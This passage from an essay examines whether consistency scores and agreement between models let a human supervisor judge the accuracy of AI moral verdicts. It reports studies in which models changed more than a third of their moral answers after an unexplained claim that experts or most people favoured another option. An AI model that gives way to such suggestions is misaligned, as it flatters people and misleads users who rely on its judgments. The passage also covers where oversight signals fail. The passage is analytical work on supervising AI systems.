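It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from coherence. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues came close to the results of Wen and colleagues with methods that use much less compute. On the maths task, showing the model four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, probably because the examples showed it what kind of answer to give. On the Alpaca task, one randomly labelled example worked almost as well as several correct ones.

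Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original method. In their attempt on Alpaca, the labels reached about 75 per cent accuracy, then fell to about 46 per cent as the search continued. A developer without an answer key would not have known when to stop the search.

### When coherence leads to the right answers

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain mathematically why such methods can work. They define the coherence of a set of answers by how probable the whole set is according to the model. The more probable the set, the fewer bits (yes-or-no units of information) someone with access to the model would need to write it down. Let B be the number of bits needed for the full set of right answers, and suppose the developer has reference answers for N randomly chosen questions. If the method balances accuracy on those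 questions against coherence on all of them, then with 95 per cent probability:

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4B + 11.5) ÷ N)

With 10,000 reference answers, the formula guarantees accuracy of at least 85 per cent if B is 50 and 55 per cent if B is 500, but it guarantees nothing if B is 2,500 or more. A model that gives yes and no equal probability needs one bit for every question, so B quickly becomes too large. Coherence is therefore a useful guide only if the right answers already form a pattern to which the model assigns high probability.

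The proof also requires some reference answers. For methods that use coherence alone, Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture and some early experiments. In one, a small model's accuracy on maths problems rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent after 40 rounds. But in preliminary runs, some models settled on coherent answers that were less often right. Qiu and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing half of the new answers from the original model.

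Wen and colleagues demonstrated the same condition with a task designed so that the model would fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but did not tell the model this rule. The model's coherent labels were no more accurate than guesses, because nothing in its training connected good poetry with the sun.

A more serious problem arises when the model finds the wrong coherent pattern. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several label-free methods, including a substitute for Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. On maths problems, most methods lost more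 than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political claims about what society ought to do, which have no agreed answer. The methods assigned similar confidence to both, although their confidence in the political claims should have been much lower. A developer who trained a moral adviser on labels from these methods could therefore make it confident about contested questions without noticing.

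Qiu and colleagues compare coherence training to *reflective equilibrium*, a process described by the philosopher John Rawls in which a person revises their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. The result depends on the person's starting views. If a model had learned only from the writings of people who accepted slavery, the most coherent labels might well be those that mark slavery as acceptable. Training on those labels would make the model's verdicts more consistent, partly by removing the few that condemned slavery.

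## What a supervisor can infer from a consistency score

A supervisor of a model's moral advice usually has no answer key. She can only reword a question or ask it again and see whether the verdict changes. How much she can infer from the result depends on how often the model's right verdicts are stable and how often its wrong ones are, and she can't observe either rate.

### A screening calculation

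Suppose a model gives 2,000 verdicts and 85 per cent are right. When the supervisor rewords the questions and asks them again, 95 per cent of the right verdicts and 80 per cent of the wrong ones stay the same.

| | Stable | Unstable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,615 | 85 | 1,700 |
| Wrong | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Share right | 87% | 59% | 85% |

Without the test, a verdict is 85 per cent likely to be right. Learning that it is stable raises the figure to 87 per cent, and learning that it is unstable lowers it to 59 per cent. Instability is the stronger evidence because it is rare. Of the 2,000 verdicts, 1,855 are stable, so the figure for stable verdicts must be close to the overall 85 per cent. Unstable verdicts are still right more often than not, so the supervisor should check them rather than reverse them.

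The next table changes only how often wrong verdicts are stable.

| Wrong verdicts that are stable | Stable verdicts that are right | Unstable verdicts that are right | Share of all errors that are unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 26% | 80% |
| 50% | 92% | 36% | 50% |
| 80% | 87% | 59% | 20% |
| 90% | 86% | 74% | 10% |
| 95% | 85% | 85% | 5% |
| 99% | 84% | 97% | 1% |

If wrong verdicts are as stable as right ones, the test can't help tell them apart, and if wrong verdicts are more stable, a stable verdict is more likely to be wrong than an unstable one. The supervisor can't tell which row of the table applies because she sees only the overall share of stable verdicts. In the original example that share is 93 per cent, and it would be the same if right and wrong verdicts were each stable 93 per cent of the time.

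Some real models are close to the worthless row, as Gemma 2 was on Hariprasad's medical licensing questions. For others, consistency is a weak sign of accuracy. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students had models answer hard science and mathematics questions 50 times each. Across questions, the correlation between agreement among the 50 answers and accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model and task. On the science questions, the most common answer from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was right 48 per cent of the time. Disagreement was again more informative than agreement, because accuracy rose only to 52 per cent when at least 40 of the 50 answers agreed, while the published figures imply that it fell to about 35 per cent when fewer did.

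### Sending unstable verdicts to people

Using instability to choose which verdicts to review works only if, across questions, the model's unstable verdicts are wrong more often than its stable ones. In the first example, a reviewer who reads the 145 unstable verdicts finds 60 errors, compared with about 22 expected in 145 verdicts chosen at random. Correcting the 60 raises accuracy from 85 to 88 per cent. The other 240 errors are in the stable verdicts, which the reviewer doesn't read.

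The reviewer must also be able to settle the case. Models are least consistent on dilemmas that tend to divide people, where another person's view may add an opinion without correcting anything. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates a model's uncertainty about what people think, which more human labels can reduce, from real disagreement among people, which more labels can't reduce. The test used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model predicted how 100 people's judgments of the logical relation between the sentences would split.

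For the same number of new labels, choosing pairs by the model's estimated ignorance removed 83 per cent more error than choosing them by its total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels worked about as well, so the more elaborate method has yet to show an advantage over counting labels. A supervisor can apply the basic idea by sending an unstable moral case to several people. If they disagree, the model's inconsistency may reflect a real dispute.

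Lail found that asking a model how sure it is gives unreliable answers, although it would be simpler than measuring consistency. When a model had to predict the rolls of loaded dice, its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 for dice it had no information about.

### Ranking models

No study has established that more consistent models are more accurate on moral questions, so a supervisor cannot assume that the most consistent model is the most accurate. In Ding's results, GPT-4.1 answered more consistently than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (89 against 82 per cent self-agreement on average), but its most common answer was right slightly less often (48 against 52 per cent). Among three Claude models, Opus 4.7 was the most consistent and Sonnet 4.6 the most accurate, though their accuracy differed by about two of 48 questions.

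In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how consistently 25 models judged texts when the wording of the instructions changed. They withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because the right answer came first in every pair, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect.

A supervisor can use a consistency score to rule out a model. If a model changes its verdict on 30 per cent of equivalent pairs, it is wrong at least 15 per cent of the time, so a supervisor who needs 90 per cent accuracy can reject it. She needs other evidence to choose among the remaining models.

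### Accepting stable verdicts automatically

Accepting stable verdicts without checking them is the most demanding use of a consistency score, because the verdicts must be right often enough to go unchecked, not just more often than unstable ones. In the first example, 13 per cent of the accepted verdicts would be wrong. For GPT-4.1 on Ding's science questions, 48 per cent would be wrong.

The supervisor can measure the error rate only with a labelled sample. If she wants to be 95 per cent sure that no more than 5 per cent of stable verdicts are wrong, she can have people judge 59 randomly chosen stable verdicts and start accepting verdicts only if all 59 are right. A model with an error rate of exactly 5 per cent would pass this test about one time in twenty (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). The model in the example would pass about three times in 10,000.

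More formal methods use labelled cases to set a confidence threshold, above which a model's verdicts agree with people's at a guaranteed rate. They assume that the model disagrees with people less as its confidence rises. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found that this assumption fails as the model chooses among more options, and restored it by splitting the decision into two stages. The guarantee is still about agreement with people, so it is of little use for dilemmas on which people disagree.

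### Tracking a model across versions

A supervisor can use consistency scores to notice that a new version of a model behaves differently, even if the scores have no known link to accuracy. But she needs to know how much the results change when the model has not changed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined a model that judges chatbots' replies on a benchmark called Arena-Hard. An unchanged rerun moved the overall score by only about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2 per cent of the prompts.

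A model's overall score can stay about the same while many of its verdicts change, and those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. A supervisor comparing two versions of a model should keep the individual verdicts and run the old version twice. If the rerun changes 8 per cent of the verdicts and the new version changes 20 per cent, the supervisor should look for an explanation for the difference of about 12 percentage points.

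A change in a model's consistency score does not by itself show whether the model has improved. A Google DeepMind team more than halved a model's flip rate without clearly improving its moral judgment. A rise in consistency is therefore little reason to approve a new version, though a sudden fall is a good reason to investigate it.

### Errors that survive every rewording

The test misses any mistake that a model makes every time. On 28 per cent of the science questions put to GPT-4.1, every student who tested the question found that at least 80 per cent of the answers agreed and no more than 30 per cent were right. The students wrote their own prompts, so a supervisor who reworded the instructions would probably have missed these errors too. Only two or three students tested a typical question, though, and Ding suspects that a few of the reference answers are wrong.

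Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in every order for only 56 per cent of them. Asking each question fifty times in one order would not have revealed this.

A model may also change a stable verdict as soon as someone disagrees with it. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine models 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS and 1,000 factual ones, each with two options. They then added a note saying, without giving a reason, that experts or most respondents favoured one option. The table shows how often the strongest notes changed the models' answers.

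| Questions | Wrong answer changed after a right suggestion | Right answer changed after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can filter suggestions about facts to some extent but are "direction-blind" on moral questions. The moral result has a serious weakness, because before any suggestion the models matched the reference answers on 50.3 per cent of the moral questions, about the rate expected from chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the reference answers, one would expect it to accept right and wrong suggestions equally often.

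The models' moral ability probably doesn't fully explain the result. GPT-4o scored 48.6 per cent in this study, while the weakest model Machidon and colleagues tested, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, matched the human majority on 78.5 per cent of the ETHICS items they selected. Turning this study's items into two-option questions may have made them harder to understand. The study therefore doesn't establish that models can't tell good moral suggestions from bad ones.

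It does show that more than a third of moral answers changed because of a bare claim about what others think, and that finding doesn't depend on the reference answers. Even when the model had given an answer that matched the reference a probability above 90 per cent, wrong suggestions changed 41.2 per cent of the moral answers and 19.3 per cent of the factual ones. A model would almost always repeat such answers if asked again, so resampling would have made them look secure. These figures pool seven models, and the confident moral answers may come disproportionately from models whose answers change easily.

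Telling the models to judge independently of outside consensus more than halved the rates at which they accepted suggestions on moral questions, to 17.2 per cent for right suggestions and 16.3 per cent for wrong ones. A consistency score that counted every change of answer as a fault would rise sharply, even though the models were no better at choosing which suggestions to accept.

### Asking other models

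A supervisor can also ask several models and trust the verdicts they share. This works well if the models' errors are independent. Suppose three models are each right on 85 per cent of yes-or-no questions. With independent errors, a unanimous verdict is right 99 per cent of the time. If half of each model's errors fall on questions that all three get wrong, the figure is about 90 per cent. If the models make all the same errors, it is 85 per cent, no better than asking one model.

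Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

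Goel and colleagues also found, in a study of 130 models, that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They compared only models from different developers, and measured how much more two models' answers agree than their accuracies alone would produce. This matters for supervision because a model tends to accept errors it would make itself. In one of their tests, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct more often than a Llama model's (71 against 67 per cent), although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 against 41 per cent).

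If two models both answer a yes-or-no moral question wrongly, they must give the same answer, so errors on the same questions count as agreement. The results of Machidon and colleagues suggest that models often err on the same questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each departed from the human majority on about 11 per cent of items. If these departures had been independent, any two models would have agreed on about 80 per cent of items, but they agreed on 91 per cent. When one model departed from the majority, any given other model also did so about 60 per cent of the time. The models may have been right in some of these shared departures, since each majority came from only three people.

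A majority vote among models doesn't reliably identify the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a supervisor without an answer key would not have known which one.

Disagreement between models is again more useful than agreement. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, had nine models place Middle Eastern political parties on scales from −10 to +10. The models agreed closely overall, which Gara treats as evidence of reliability only, because comparing them with one another can't reveal a bias they all share. But when they rated the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham on its stance towards the regime, five put it near −10 and four between +7 and +8. They agreed on the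 facts but differed on whether "the regime" meant the one the group had overthrown or the one it now ran. The disagreement showed that the question was ambiguous, and a supervisor could then rewrite it.

### What a sound report would contain

A consistency score is much more useful alongside a measure of validity. For questions on which people largely agree, this could be accuracy on a labelled sample, reported separately for stable and unstable verdicts. A reader could then fill in the screening table without guessing. For disputed questions, measuring how far the model's verdicts are from the split among people is more informative than scoring them against a single reference answer.

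A report also needs a human baseline. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 400 people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney, and presented six of the choices twice in each of three to five sessions. Depending on the choice, people gave an answer other than their most common one 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when there were more trade-offs. The flip rate between two of a person's answers could be up to twice as high. A model that flips on 15 per cent of such cases may therefore be no less steady than a person. The comparison shouldn't entirely excuse the model's flips, because some people may have changed their minds on reflection, which a model that starts each conversation afresh can't do.

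The report should also give the resampling noise floor for each model separately, because an average can hide opposite results, as it does in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. Surface edits flipped 7.3 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts, while repeated runs of the unedited dilemmas disagreed in only 3.9 per cent of cases. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 8.2 and 13.4 per cent. So the edits made GPT-4.1 less stable but had no visible effect on DeepSeek V3 beyond its usual variation.

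Bellibatlu and colleagues give each judge two wordings of a prompt, each twice. They measure how often the judge agrees with itself on the same wording, then subtract how often it agrees across wordings. A very noisy judge can look insensitive to wording by this measure because its agreement on the same wording is already low. They therefore don't interpret the difference when that agreement is below 90 per cent. In one of their comparisons, a judge seemed less affected by wording when it ran inside an agent program, but only because its answers to the identical prompt had become so inconsistent. A report should give both agreement rates as well as the difference.

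Finally, a supervisor needs separate results for clear and disputed cases, which *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports for people's choices between kidney patients. In a test with equal numbers of each, an overall flip rate of 10 per cent could mean 10 per cent on both kinds, or 1 per cent on clear cases and 19 per cent on disputed ones. A model with the second pattern would be much safer to consult on clear cases, such as whether to steal from a child.

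### The case for a cheap signal

People who use consistency scores can reply that most supervisors will never have such a report. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that their score needs no reference answers, and that reference answers are usually unavailable. They also argue that a judge whose verdict changes between two equivalent wordings is unusable as a measuring instrument, however accurate it seems on average.

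Ding offers some support for using agreement as a coarse signal. Sampling a model only until its answers agreed took 60 per cent fewer samples, with no increase in errors. On 50 science questions, agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness. Two other signals that need no labels, the model's stated confidence and the probability it gave to its answer being true, had correlations of 0.21 and 0.19. The margins of error were too wide to rank the three.

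This is a good argument for using the score to decide what to check first or to notice that a model has changed. If a supervisor has time to read only 145 of 2,000 verdicts, even a weak signal is usually better than choosing at random. But the argument doesn't justify accepting stable verdicts unread. That requires human labels, though not many on clear questions. A supervisor who can reword 2,000 questions can probably have people judge 59 of the answers. On disputed dilemmas this check would be harder, because the people judging would disagree with one another.
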